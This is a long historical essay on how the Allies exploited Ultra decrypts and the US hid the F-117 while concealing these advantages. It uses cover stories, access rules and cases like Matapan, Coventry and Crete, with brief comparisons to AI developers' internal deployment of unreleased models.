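# Using a capability advantage in secret: Ultra, the F-117 and AI models kept inside their developers

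## The problem of using an advantage without revealing it

A capability advantage is something one side can do that its rivals cannot yet do or counter. States at war and competing companies sometimes hold such an advantage without their rivals knowing. In the Second World War, the Allies could read many of Germany's most secret radio messages. In the 1980s, the United States Air Force had an attack aircraft built to evade Soviet radar. Today, AI companies use new models internally before anyone outside can use them. The holder gains by using the advantage, but use leaves traces, and a rival who interprets them correctly may learn to counter or copy the advantage.

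Suppose a navy knows only from a decrypted message that five supply ships will cross a stretch of sea on Thursday night. It can send bombers and probably sink them, but the enemy's staff will then wonder how the bombers found the ships. If they conclude that their cipher has been broken, they will replace it, and the navy will lose this way of finding later convoys. The navy can instead let the ships pass and keep its source. Or it can send a scouting plane where the convoy's lookouts will see it, then attack an hour later, so that the enemy thinks the plane found the ships.

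Some invented numbers show how much depends on that plane. If every unexplained attack carries a one-in-four chance of prompting a new cipher, the navy can expect to catch about four convoys before it loses the source. If the scouting flight cuts the risk to one in fifty, it can expect about fifty. (Real risks do not stay constant, since suspicion builds up.)

British commanders in the Mediterranean faced this choice. In *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, the historian Hinsley (1993), who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, recalled that they could not attack a ship until a British aircraft or submarine had sighted it and sent a report that the Germans and Italians would intercept. The crew did not know that they had been put there on purpose.

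American troops in North Africa were less careful with intelligence from codes far simpler than the ciphers Hinsley described. A document released by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, describes an incident in 1943, when the US II Corps was moving on Bizerte. Codebreakers solved a message in a low-grade field code, which gave the time and place of a German attack on an American division. They solved it late, and officers radioed the warning to the units concerned over an insecure system. The attack failed, but afterwards the Germans drastically revised their low-grade tactical codes. The instructors who used the story as an example of bad handling clearly thought the Germans had overheard the warning, though the order of events does not prove it.

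### What makes a capability clandestine

When a rival discovers a secret capability, the holder's loss depends on what the rival can do with the knowledge. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by the political scientists Green and Long (2017), contrasts a tank, which works just as well after the enemy has learned about it, with alleged American efforts to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. Those methods exploit flaws in the missiles, and North Korean engineers who understood the flaws could repair them.

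Green and Long call this second kind a clandestine capability, one that loses much of its military value once an enemy knows enough to counter it. The enemy's countermeasure might be a new cipher, a new radar or a repaired flaw. Their clearest historical case is the American tracking of Soviet missile submarines. The United States was very good at this in the 1960s and kept it secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines harder to hear. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover even some of their tracking ability.

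In *Selective Disclosure*, the defence analyst Mahnken (2020) distinguishes programmes that are clandestine in this sense from classified ones. A classified programme is any project that a government hides to delay the other side's response, whether or not knowing about it would be enough to defeat it. Governments also hide breakthroughs to keep others from imitating them. Imitation is probably a more natural worry than countermeasures for a company whose competitors want to sell the same product.

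Allied codebreaking fits Green and Long's definition of a clandestine capability almost perfectly. Hinsley thought that if the Germans had confirmed their ciphers were unsafe, they could have made them safe by steps that were "not easy but not impossible". Stealth aircraft fit less well. Green and Long count stealth as clandestine, but their own example of a tank suggests it belongs somewhere in between. An American intelligence estimate of 1985, summarised by Mahnken, held that the Soviets knew of the plans for stealth aircraft but that their air defences would still be vulnerable for at least another decade.

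Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a strategist's review of Green and Long's later work, objects that people in the Pentagon say "capability" when they mean hardware. The Pentagon defines a capability as the ability to carry out a task, and the weapon is only the tool. A government can therefore announce what it can do and hide how it does it. For example, the United States could say that it had planes that radar struggled to find and still keep their shape and materials secret. This does not work for codebreaking, because the whole secret is that the government can read the messages.

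### Cover, secret service and internal use

People speak loosely of "secret use" for practices that carry quite different risks.

The Allies used their decrypts constantly and hid the source. Ultra was intelligence from decrypted high-grade enemy ciphers, above all those of two German machines, Enigma and Lorenz. Enigma was an electro-mechanical device that used rotors and plugs to replace each typed letter with another, and the recipient needed a machine on the same settings to decode the message. The settings changed every midnight on as many as fifty separate networks, so the codebreakers needed a machine of their own, the Bombe, along with German operators' mistakes and captured material. Lorenz, a more complex machine that the Bletchley staff called Fish, carried messages between Berlin and its senior army commanders. The codebreakers needed Colossus, an early electronic computer, to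 read these messages quickly.

Ultra was protected in use by cover, a believable false explanation for an action or knowledge that really came from the secret. The scouting plane over the convoy is an example. The Americans made cover part of certain officers' jobs. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, wrote to General Eisenhower in March 1944 that every American field command receiving Ultra would get one or more officers trained to handle it. These officers were to advise on using Ultra so that "the security of the source is not endangered", according to the letter, which is reproduced in an army study among the NSA's records.

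The US Air Force instead kept the F-117 out of combat, as far as anyone has shown, for five years after declaring it ready for war in October 1983. During that time it based the aircraft at a remote airfield in Nevada and did not acknowledge that they existed. Stealth makes an aircraft hard to detect, chiefly by radar, which sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. The F-117's flat, angled surfaces reflected most of the waves away from the radar, and its materials absorbed some of the rest, so a radar could detect it only at much shorter range. An air raid by such an aircraft is hard to pass off as something else, but the Air Force could choose not to send it. Mahnken writes that the Air Force nearly used the F-117 against Libya in 1986, but that Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, was reluctant to reveal its existence. That is a forgone use, meaning an action that the holder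 of a capability could have taken with it but did not, in order to protect the secret.

AI developers can use an unreleased model as much as they like without a cover story, because they run it on their own computers. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Its developer trains a very large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values, on text, program code and other data until it can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. The finished model is a file of numbers, and the company can run it for its own staff long before releasing it to customers.

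Internal deployment is a company's use of a model it built for real work, before or without public release. In a restricted release, by contrast, the company announces the model but gives access only to chosen organisations. A convoy sunk with the help of Ultra could make the enemy wonder how it had been found, whereas competitors see at most the results of internal deployment, such as a product that arrives sooner than they expected. A company may keep a model in-house without wishing to deceive anyone, because it is still testing the model or lacks the computing power to serve the public.

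### Five dates in the life of a capability

Mahnken compares different kinds of secrets by dating five events. Initiation is when the holder authorises the programme. Deployment is when the capability first becomes operational. Unveiling is when the holder publicly acknowledges it, and employment is when forces use it in combat. Compromise is when an adversary learns in detail what it can do, which allows the adversary to copy or counter it. For an openly developed weapon, initiation and unveiling usually happen together. Secrecy separates them, and the order of the later events depends on the kind of secret.

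| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Initiation: no single date; Britain concentrated its codebreaking in one organisation in the 1920s | Deployment: spring 1940 | Employment: spring 1941 | Unveiling: 1970s | Compromise: none by Germany during the war |
| F-117 | Initiation: November 1978 | Deployment: October 1983 | Unveiling: November 1988 | Employment: 1989, in Panama | Compromise: 1999 at the latest, after Serbian forces shot one down |

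The Allies used Ultra about thirty years before anyone in authority revealed it. The Pentagon, by contrast, acknowledged the F-117 about a year before its first known combat mission.

Some of these entries are judgement calls. Bletchley read Enigma messages regularly from the spring of 1940. But according to an earlier Hinsley lecture, also titled *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992), commanders could make no practical use of the messages from the campaigns in Norway and France, because they lacked secure procedures and the expertise to handle them.

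It is also hard to say when the F-117 was revealed and how far its technology was compromised. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States was developing stealth technology, but the Pentagon then said nothing about having built and fielded an aircraft. The Serbs recovered wreckage in 1999 and reportedly passed pieces to Russia, but it is uncertain how much Russian engineers learned from them.

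Some capabilities never pass through all five events. Mahnken mentions Tacit Blue, an experimental stealth surveillance aircraft that flew 135 missions between 1982 and 1985, never entered production, and stayed unacknowledged until 1996. The scheme also must be adapted for AI, since a software company doesn't engage in combat. A model's deployment and employment more or less coincide, when staff start giving it real work.

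A rival can ruin a secret without discovering it. In February 1942 German submarines in the Atlantic switched from a three-rotor Enigma to a four-rotor one, and Bletchley could not read their traffic until December, although the Germans had not established that anyone was reading the old machine. A secret can therefore be lost even if its holder never uses it. A holder deciding when to act has to estimate two chances: survival after use, the chance that the secret still works after one use, and persistence, the chance that an unused secret still works one period later. If persistence is low, there is little point in saving the secret for a better opportunity. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) examine the related problem of when a state gains more by showing a rival what it can do.

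### What to ask of each case

Three questions apply to any of these advantages: how the holder hid it, what hiding it cost, and how it came out.

Hiding a capability involves both deceiving the rival and withholding information from one's own people. American officials protect their most sensitive weapons through special access programmes, which admit only a short list of named people. As a result, Green and Long report, many players even in classified war games do not know what their own side has. One organiser described the secret weapons in such games as "magic pixie dust", because players must trust that the weapons exist and will work.

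Secrecy has drawbacks beyond the missions a holder gives up. By the figures Mahnken cites, it added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the price of the B-2, the stealth bomber that followed the F-117. Other drawbacks appear only in battle. The French army of the 1860s developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy that it had little opportunity to work out how best to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the war with Prussia that followed. Holmes argues more generally that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions is likely to disappoint. A hidden weapon also can't deter an enemy. "There's no deterrence in a black program," as Ronald Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth put it. A company that keeps a model to itself has no enemy to deter, but it gives up whatever customers would have paid for access.

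The holder of a secret may reveal it by choice, or it may come out against the holder's will, sometimes by accident. The United States accidentally exposed a stealth helicopter it had never acknowledged when the aircraft crashed during the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. It also matters who finds out. Hinsley told his Cambridge audience that in 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley was passing decrypts to Moscow through the embassy in London, so the Soviet government knew much more about Ultra than the British had meant to tell it. But the Germans, the only ones who could have changed the ciphers, continued to trust them.

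## How the Allies acted on Ultra and disguised its source, 1940–1945

For five years the Allies read German messages and acted on them, yet the Germans kept trusting their ciphers. This was partly because Allied office routines controlled details such as who signed for a sheet of paper and how much a pilot heard at his briefing.

### The path of a decrypt

Early one morning in the last year of the war, an American tactical air command, which directed fighter-bombers in support of an army, received an Ultra signal reporting a large number of German vehicles in woods near Marburg. The command's chief of staff and head of intelligence ordered a reconnaissance flight over an area that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and the command redirected a squadron that was already nearby. By the end of the day the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles,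 including tanks and armoured cars. The story comes from the army study in the NSA's records, which draws on the reports of American officers who handled Ultra in the field.

A message like that one began as Morse code from a German transmitter. Listening stations took it down and sent it to Bletchley Park, where a section called Hut 6 worked on German army and air force Enigma. Hut 6 had to find the key, which was the day's machine settings for one network. Hinsley recalled that the keys with the highest priority "would be out by breakfast". For the rest of the day the staff could read each new message on those networks as soon as it arrived.

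Hut 3 staff then repaired garbled passages in the German, translated the text into English and added notes. They kept to the facts and left estimates to others. The English could still mislead. When a British adviser wrote that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain amount of fuel, meaning it had that much on hand, some American readers did not understand him.

Field commands normally received a summary or paraphrase instead of the full translation (Gilbert, *Churchill and Intelligence*, 2011). Germans who captured one would not find their own side's words in it.

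Bletchley re-enciphered the English text and radioed it to a Special Liaison Unit, a small, mostly British detachment attached to a headquarters in the field. Only the unit held the ciphers for Ultra. It usually delivered messages four times a day, but during operations it delivered the most urgent ones, marked with four or five Zs, as soon as they came in. At an American headquarters, an Ultra officer signed for each message and showed it to the people entitled to see it, or briefed them on it. He then destroyed it or returned it to the unit to destroy. If he needed it again, he could ask Hut 3.

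### Who could know, and what they could keep

The British and Americans agreed on common regulations for Europe, North Africa and the Middle East, which took effect on 1 April 1944. After the war the US Communications Intelligence Board, or USCIB, collected them in a study of wartime practice, USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*. (COMINT, communications intelligence, is information from intercepted messages.)

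At an American army headquarters, the rules allowed Ultra to be seen by the commander, his chief of staff, the heads of intelligence and operations, and any other intelligence officers the commander specially approved. The air force had a similar list. A corps, the next formation down, received Ultra only if it was operating independently and the army group commander had special authority to include it. Commanders could apply to add people, and at least two American headquarters did.

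Every recipient read the regulations and signed a form saying he understood the penalties for breaking secrecy during or after the war. The liaison units kept lists of recipients' names and sent copies to London or Washington. An officer who left his post lost his access and signed another undertaking.

The regulations barred commanders from ordering a liaison unit anywhere the enemy would probably capture it. They were less strict about officers who knew Ultra well and were moving to another job, calling it only "highly undesirable" to send them where they might be captured.

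Headquarters below an army group had to destroy original Ultra messages and could keep no record that gave a clue to the source. How long they could hold a message depended on how close the enemy was. Recipients could not carry messages with them or send them out of the building. They had to ask the liaison unit to forward a message, even to a colleague who was also entitled to see it.

A summary that contained Ultra came under the same restrictions as the original message, so staffs tried to keep Ultra out of their ordinary reports. The regulations allowed two exceptions. An officer could include a fact if another source had also reported it. He could also include the identity and position of German units once enough time had passed for the Germans to suppose that the Allies had found out some other way.

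The regulations also required commanders to camouflage any action so that the enemy could not conclude that it rested on Ultra alone. They could not attack a particular target that Ultra had revealed, on land or at sea, unless aircraft or ground troops had also reconnoitred it. A passing tactical gain was "not sufficient ground for taking any risk of compromising the source". Orders to units that did not know about Ultra could never contain the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, or the name of a ship that Ultra had revealed. Pilots heard only details that they needed for the mission and that the Allies might have obtained from another source, such as a reconnaissance flight.

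The American regulations of August 1945 for lower-grade intelligence are even more explicit about reconnaissance. Commanders were to send it out whenever practicable, early enough before an attack and in such a way that the enemy would believe it had prompted the attack. The regulations covered simpler codes, the study of radio traffic and plain-language messages, and let this material go down to corps headquarters. Anyone passing on conclusions to officers outside the system had to leave out exact figures and times from the enemy's message.

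Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, sent his generals many anxious reminders about secrecy, but he was willing to make exceptions himself. On 4 May 1941 he wanted General Wavell, the commander in the Middle East, to see a decrypt about the German force outside Tobruk. It showed that the Germans were exhausted, could only hold their ground until the 15th Panzer Division arrived, and had orders not to advance beyond Sollum without permission, except to reconnoitre. Churchill asked Brigadier Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, to send the translated text instead of the usual summary because he thought it "more impressive than paraphrase". Gilbert adds that Wavell's copy carried the prefix OL, the kind of prefix used for reports from an individual spy, so anyone else who saw it would have taken it for an agent's message. Wavell attacked in the middle of May and failed.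 Hinsley judged that Ultra did nothing to prevent the failure.

### Boniface and other invented sources

The prefix on Wavell's message was part of a wider cover story. In the early years of the war, the British passed on all their decrypts of high-grade ciphers as information from secret agents. The best known of these imaginary agents was Boniface, and Churchill kept using the name with generals who knew what it meant. In November 1942, as Rommel's army began to retreat from El Alamein, he telegraphed to General Alexander, "Presume you have read all the Boniface."

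An invented spy is good cover because an enemy who hears of him will hunt for a traitor and leave the cipher machines alone. But the disguise also confused the people who were supposed to use the information. Brigadier Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later told the Americans that the reports had gone to three groups of officials. Some knew the truth and used the reports properly. Others guessed the truth and sometimes used the reports badly. They were a security risk because the Government Code and Cypher School, which ran Bletchley Park, had no control over them. The rest had no imagination and threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels". According to USCIB, the British dropped the disguise by the end of 1943, apparently for political reasons and not because it had failed as cover.

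Staffs in the field still invented sources when they needed to. The French First Army fought under the American-led Sixth Army Group in 1944 and 1945 but was not allowed to suspect that Ultra existed. On the few occasions when a decrypt was urgent for French operations, two American officers assembled a roughly correct story from agents' reports and reconnaissance and passed it down. The French also received the army group's general estimates, which Ultra had made more accurate, but complained for about six months that the Americans were putting German strength far too low. Only then did they begin to have some confidence in the figures.

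The US Navy never showed decrypts to its commanders hunting submarines in the Atlantic. It gave them estimates of U-boat positions and attributed these to direction finding, in which several stations take bearings on a radio transmitter to locate it. According to USCIB, the Germans concluded that the Allies had new or greatly improved devices for detecting submarines at long range. Messages passing intelligence to American submarine captains in the Pacific included slang so that they would not read like translations from Japanese.

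### Real sources used as cover

Reconnaissance was better cover than an imaginary agent because the enemy could see the aircraft and overhear its report. If the crew were captured, even a truthful account would support the cover story, because they did not know why they had been sent.

This method needed many reconnaissance flights, and the Royal Air Force was bad at them in the first year of the war. Sebastian Cox, of the RAF's historical branch, says in *Air Intelligence* (1997), the published proceedings of a Royal Air Force Historical Society symposium, that Bomber Command lost eight aircraft on its first 48 reconnaissance missions and that the loss rate over France in 1940 rose above 40 per cent. The loss rate fell only when the RAF adopted the ideas of Sidney Cotton, who had flown secret photographic missions for the intelligence service before the war. By the later campaigns, reconnaissance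 was so frequent that an extra flight was not unusual.

Staffs could also attribute information from Ultra to an easier code or to tactical radio signals, which the Germans must have expected the Allies to overhear. The intelligence section of the US Ninth Air Force did this after German jets appeared on the Western Front. Its radio listeners noticed that whenever jets were flying, ordinary fighters were also flying well behind the front, for no clear reason. Ultra showed that these fighters were guarding the airfields while the jets took off and landed. The section could then publish this explanation as a "guess" from the radio traffic. Its officers might have guessed correctly without Ultra, but with less confidence.

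In Italy, the staff often had to warn a front-line army that a German division was on its way without revealing that they knew this from Ultra. If aerial photographs or prisoners also pointed to the move, the staff cited them, but they could not invent such evidence. Otherwise, they could write that the Germans would probably need reinforcements after their losses and list five divisions that might come, including the right one. Once better evidence arrived from another source, they could name the division.

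American airmen disguised their choice of targets in much the same way. In March 1945 a decrypt showed that two factories, which the Allies knew about but had never bombed, were making all the ammunition for German medium field howitzers in the west. The Ninth Air Force destroyed both within hours. It also bombed at least two similar places nearby as cover, so airmen risked their lives, and people on the ground probably died, partly to keep Ultra secret.

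Sometimes the Allies hardly needed cover. In one period, their tactical air forces were attacking towns and villages about a dozen miles behind the front every day. If Ultra showed that a German division was assembling in one of these villages, the staff added the village to the next list of targets. Such an attack was unlikely to arouse suspicion, even though it seems to stretch the rule about reconnaissance, because the Allies were already bombing similar villages and might well have hit this one without secret knowledge.

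The people who carried out orders based on Ultra usually did not know it was the source. Lewis Powell, who became an American Ultra officer and later a Supreme Court justice, recalls in his *ULTRA Memoir* crossing the Atlantic on the *Queen Mary* with some 17,000 troops. After about three and a half days, the captain told the officers that the Admiralty had warned of U-boats on the usual route. The ship made a long detour to the north and arrived a day and a half late. Powell later thought the warning might have come from Ultra.

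### Cape Matapan, March 1941

The best-known example of reconnaissance as cover comes from the Mediterranean. In March 1941 the British were shipping troops and supplies from Egypt to Greece, and the Italian navy planned to attack the convoys. On 25 March the Italian naval high command in Rome sent a message to its commander on Rhodes. According to Lippman, writing for Warfare History Network, it cited an earlier message by number and then read "Today 25 March is day X-3." This meant the operation was set for 28 March, but the message did not give its target or the ships involved.

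Hinsley told his Cambridge audience that the Italians used only one cipher machine, the Hagelin C-38, but that cannot be quite right, because the Bletchley codebreaker Mavis Batey worked on an Italian naval version of Enigma. Her papers on the Battle of Matapan are in a Cambridge archive, catalogued under Cambridge University Libraries' *Battle of Matapan*. Hinsley also said that a few German and Italian decrypts together made the victory possible, so the British did not rely on the "X-3" message alone.

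The British then cleared the convoys from the area and positioned their fleet. The Australian site navyhistory.au calls this a feat of deception because the Italians did not notice. The Italians also wrongly believed that German air raids had disabled two British battleships.

Around midday on 27 March a British flying boat reported three Italian heavy cruisers and a destroyer heading for Crete. Weapons and Warfare says the aircraft flew from Crete, while World War II Today identifies it as a Sunderland of 230 Squadron based at Scaramanga in Greece. The British probably needed the crew's report to learn where the Italian ships were, because the message of 25 March could not have given their position two days later. The flight also gave the Italians an innocent explanation for whatever the British did next. A short account on a hobby site, *March 28, 1941. Battle of Cape Matapan*, claims that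 the British directed the aircraft carefully for that purpose. This fits Hinsley's description of the rule in the Mediterranean that the British had to sight a ship before attacking it, though the site is a weak source for the details of one flight.

On the morning of 28 March, a scout plane from the Italian battleship *Vittorio Veneto* found a British cruiser squadron, which looked like an easy target. The British cruisers soon sighted an Italian battleship and cruisers south-west of Crete, and the British fleet later defeated the Italians. Hinsley thought it could not have done so without the decrypts. The Mediterranean is so large that a fleet needs some warning to be in the right place.

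Italian officers trying to work out afterwards how the British had found them could have started with the flying boat. A warship steaming at twenty knots covers about 400 sea miles between noon and eight the next morning, more than enough to get from Alexandria to the waters south of Crete, so the sighting was enough to explain the British fleet's arrival. It could not explain the convoys' disappearance if they had cleared the area before the flying boat made its report, but the officers could easily have put an empty stretch of sea down to luck. A British report of the time, reproduced by World War II Today, credits air reconnaissance and leaves out the decrypts, so British readers without access to Ultra got the same explanation.

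### The convoys to North Africa

Matapan was a single battle, and one lucky flight could account for it. The campaign against Axis supply ships was harder to disguise because it went on for well over a year. German and Italian forces in North Africa depended on fuel, tanks and ammunition that came across the sea from Italy and Greece. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley broke the Hagelin machine cipher that the Italians used for messages about this shipping. According to Hinsley, the number of decrypts rose from 600 in July 1941 to 4,000 in July 1942, the busiest month. (In his lecture the following year he spoke of 2,000 a day at the peak, which can't be squared with this.)

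The decrypts often gave a convoy's sailing date, route and cargo. The British then sent an aircraft to find the convoy before ships, submarines or bombers attacked it. In November 1941, after the British had sunk two convoys bound for Benghazi, Churchill asked Menzies whether a naval signal from Malta containing convoy details had put Ultra at risk. Menzies replied that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded" with what the decrypts had shown.

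Later that month, decrypts revealed that two tankers, the *Maritza* and the *Procida*, were carrying aviation fuel to Benghazi. Churchill telegraphed Admiral Cunningham, who commanded the Mediterranean fleet, to ask what he meant to do about the ships heading there. Both tankers were sunk within a day. In the same week Churchill told General Auchinleck, Wavell's successor, that Ultra could enter the battle zone only as statements on Auchinleck's own authority, with "not too close a coincidence" between them and the original.

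Hinsley, who was also the official historian of British intelligence in the war, gave figures for the results. Before and during Auchinleck's offensive of November 1941, losses of Axis supply ships rose from 20 to 50 per cent of those that sailed. He believed these losses stopped Rommel from advancing before Auchinleck could attack. In the second half of August 1942, the British destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent and 41 per cent of the fuel, which forced Rommel to break off his attack at Alam Halfa after two days. In October, when the British attacked at El Alamein, they sank 45 per cent of the cargo.

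These figures measure the results of the whole campaign, of which Ultra was only one part. At the end of 1941 the Germans responded to their losses by sending more aircraft and 21 U-boats to the Mediterranean. They put Malta, the main British base for attacks on the convoys, out of action. The British could still read the shipping messages but no longer had enough ships and aircraft within reach to use them. The Germans could therefore reduce the sinkings without anyone in Germany or Italy discovering that the messages were being read. British results improved again in August 1942, after the British had resupplied Malta. In his account of El Alamein, Hinsley gave more weight to the British advantage of about five to one in tanks and in the air than to the decrypts.

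### How American commands took up the system

The British let a headquarters' ordinary intelligence staff handle Ultra, but the Americans put specially trained officers in charge of it, as Marshall's letter to Eisenhower required. Twenty-eight men did this job in Europe at one time or another, and only two were regular soldiers. Most had been lawyers, and the others included teachers, reporters, an engineer and a company executive. They trained at Hut 3 before joining their commands.

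An Ultra officer in the field worked in a guarded tent, van or trailer that only recipients could enter. He kept his maps on folding boards that locked together. Each morning he briefed his recipients for 15 to 30 minutes, and some officers found they needed a little showmanship to hold the generals' interest. Officers also used false job titles, such as "Russian Liaison," to satisfy curious colleagues. The secrecy still caused jealousy and hard feelings at several headquarters.

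For most of these men, Ultra was more useful for judging other intelligence than for finding targets. In Normandy, a captured German pilot said his unit was based near a town called Essay. An intelligence officer who did not receive Ultra knew of an airfield at Lessay but none at Essay, and recommended bombing Lessay at once. The Ultra officer at the next headquarters up remembered one decrypt that placed German fighters at Essay and Lonrai, and another showing that the Germans had ploughed up and trenched the field at Lessay. He had the raid called off and reconnaissance sent to the area the pilot had described. The photographs showed three airfields, one of which had not yet appeared in Ultra. American aircraft attacked all three the next day, with the pilot's statement and the photographs serving as cover for Ultra.

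The men who ran the system had plenty of complaints about it. The army study in the NSA's records describes several ways in which the precautions delayed messages or kept them from people who could have used them:

- Army headquarters had to use one-time pads, sheets of random key that the operator uses once and destroys. A unit with a cipher machine could handle at least three times as much traffic with the same number of people. Messages sent with pads also suffered more from bad reception, and operators sometimes held up important items while they waited for corrections.
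- An army and its supporting air command at first shared a liaison unit. When the two headquarters were miles apart, some Ultra officers had to drive over to collect their messages, and deliveries fell to one a day.
- Access went with an officer's title, which did not always match his work. Several Ultra officers thought that the chief target officer and the heads of the sections studying enemy units and enemy radio signals should have been recipients.
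- Hut 3 did not send much of its strategic information to armies and tactical air commands. Some Ultra officers were content with this, but others wanted to know what was happening on the rest of the front.

The rule that armies use pads instead of cipher machines had outlived its purpose. The British had introduced it in North Africa, where the Germans might have overrun an army headquarters and captured a machine. That danger was very small in western Europe, but the armies still had to use pads. Army group headquarters were allowed machines, even though they were sometimes level with the armies or in front of them.

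Corps commanders disliked getting their information second-hand. On Okinawa in 1945, an American corps ran the battle almost alone for the first three weeks. Its commander and intelligence chief insisted on reading the original Ultra messages, and the Ultra officer there warned that corps would oppose any policy that made them depend on vaguer orders from above.

The Ultra officers found good security fairly easy to achieve, except that a commander who would take the blame for a defeat at times found the temptation to act on a decrypt without cover "well-nigh irresistible". Daily reminders and periodic directives from higher headquarters did not entirely solve this, and one Ultra officer put up a poster that reduced the regulations to five simple rules. The officers could check written summaries before they went out, but they could not censor every order a general gave or every conversation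 he had.

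## What protecting Ultra cost

The rules on cover let Allied commanders act on much of the intelligence from Ultra, as long as another source could explain the action. Sometimes there was no other source, or the intelligence never reached anyone who could use it. Historians disagree about most of the cases in which secrecy supposedly stopped the Allies from acting. The best-known story, about the bombing of Coventry, is false. There is better evidence that secrecy restricted the defence of Crete, although it probably did not cause the island's loss. The clearest evidence concerns German police messages that reported mass shootings in 1941. Prosecutors could not use these messages in court even after the war.

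### Coventry, November 1940

On the night of 14 November 1940, some 300 German bombers attacked Coventry, an industrial city in the English Midlands. They dropped 500 tons of explosives and 33,000 incendiary bombs and killed 507 civilians, according to Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, in the journal *Finest Hour*.

The story that Churchill sacrificed Coventry began in 1974 with *The Ultra Secret*, a memoir by the retired RAF officer Frederick Winterbotham. He wrote from memory that the city's name had appeared in a decrypt at 3 p.m. on the day of the raid, and that he had telephoned the news to one of Churchill's private secretaries. Two other versions soon followed. Anthony Cave Brown claimed that Churchill knew the target two days ahead. William Stevenson wrote that the spymaster William Stephenson, known as Intrepid, had advised Churchill not to evacuate Coventry because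 doing so would expose the source. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, pointed out that the three accounts contradict each other on who told Churchill and when.

McIver argued that all three were wrong, and papers from the time support him. By 12 November the British knew from Enigma that the Germans were planning a major raid called Moonlight Sonata. The decrypt referred to four targets but their locations were unclear. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had helped plan the raid, so the Air Ministry expected an important target. A captured German map marked four areas, all in the south of England. Air Intelligence told Churchill that the bombers might attack central London, Greater London, the Thames Valley, or the coast of Kent or Essex.

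Two pieces of evidence did point to the Midlands. A German pilot shot down on 9 November told his interrogators that a "colossal raid" would hit Coventry and Birmingham between 15 and 20 November. Analysts doubted him because a liaison officer at Bletchley had later information that pointed to London. Then, early on 12 November, the Air Ministry scientist R. V. Jones received a decrypt about a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham. It didn't mention Moonlight Sonata, and nobody connected it with that operation. Peter Calvocoressi, who headed the Bletchley section that dealt with German air force messages, later said that Ultra never mentioned Coventry. If McIver describes this decrypt correctly, Calvocoressi slightly overstated the case. But the analysts failed to match a city to the raid because of an ordinary intelligence mistake, not to protect Ultra.

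Just after midday on 14 November, Churchill read in a summary that the target was probably near London. If new information pointed to Coventry, Birmingham or elsewhere, the Air Ministry hoped to send its standard orders for fire engines and rescue workers in time. That afternoon he set off for a weekend in Oxfordshire. He read a newer message from Menzies in the car and told the driver to turn round, because he would not spend a peaceful night in the country while the capital was under attack. He sent the Downing Street typists home and two private secretaries to an underground shelter, then waited on the Air Ministry roof for the bombers, which did not come.

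One of those secretaries, John Colville, wrote in his diary that day that the Air Ministry was struggling to determine the target. His diary is better evidence than Winterbotham's recollection more than thirty years later. Jones, who received the same decrypts as Winterbotham, recalled that no message naming Coventry arrived that afternoon and that he travelled home wondering where the bombers would go.

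The British identified Coventry as the target only when they picked up the radio beams that guided the German bombers. The Air Ministry then sent eight bombers against the airfields in France that it expected the raiders to use, kept fighters over Coventry, and called in fire engines from the surrounding towns. A week earlier, Churchill had ordered stronger anti-aircraft defences for the city after the minister of labour complained about them. These measures failed to save Coventry, but they did not endanger Ultra, since anyone with a suitable receiver could detect the beams.

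In 1976 N. E. Evans set out the case against Winterbotham in a military journal, and Churchill's secretary John Martin, who had been with him on the night of the raid, wrote to *The Times*. People still kept telling the story. Strange History (2015) notes that David Irving, whom a British court later found to be a Holocaust denier, repeated it in a 1991 book. According to The Week's *History detective*, even top American intelligence officials have repeated it.

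### Crete, May 1941

German paratroops invaded Crete on 20 May 1941. General Bernard Freyberg, who had led the New Zealand Division in Greece, commanded about 42,000 British, New Zealand, Australian and Greek defenders. The Germans suffered more than 1,800 casualties on the first day. But that night the New Zealanders withdrew from Hill 107, which overlooked Maleme airfield in the west of the island, and the next day German transport aircraft began landing troops there. The battle was over by 1 June.

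Freyberg had known roughly what was coming. A signal of 6 May, taken from a decrypt, named Maleme, Heraklion and Retimo as the paratroops' first objectives, and a longer summary of the German plan followed on 13 May.

Freyberg's son Paul believed that the rules on Ultra had prevented his father from acting on what he knew. In *The truth about Crete* (1991), a letter to the *Spectator*, he wrote that Wavell had told his father about Ultra in a villa garden on 30 April and forbidden him to act on anything that came from Ultra alone. Most of the troops were still along the beaches. On 12 May, Freyberg sent word to Wavell that he could not hold Crete unless he had permission to act. Wavell replied the next day that the authorities in England would rather lose Crete than risk the Ultra secret.

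Some of this rests on documents. Paul Freyberg had a letter from Wavell, dated 8 May, showing that Wavell had told the general about Ultra. He did not claim to have the most important letter, that of 13 May, and he had heard much of the story from his father shortly before the general died in 1963. At the general's prompting, the official inquiry into the defeat mentioned another plan for defending Maleme that he had not carried out. Lenihan (2016) finds the son persuasive on this point in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, a self-published study of the signals and the decrypts behind them. Geoffrey Cox, an intelligence officer on the island, also suspected that Freyberg had left the ground west of the airfield empty to protect the secret.

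But Freyberg hardly needed Ultra to explain putting troops on an airfield. In November 1940 the officer then commanding on Crete had predicted landings at the same three airfields, and British troops had since practised defending Maleme against parachutists. In April two more generals had listed Maleme among the places to hold. A German officer who found it strongly defended would have had little reason to suspect a broken cipher.

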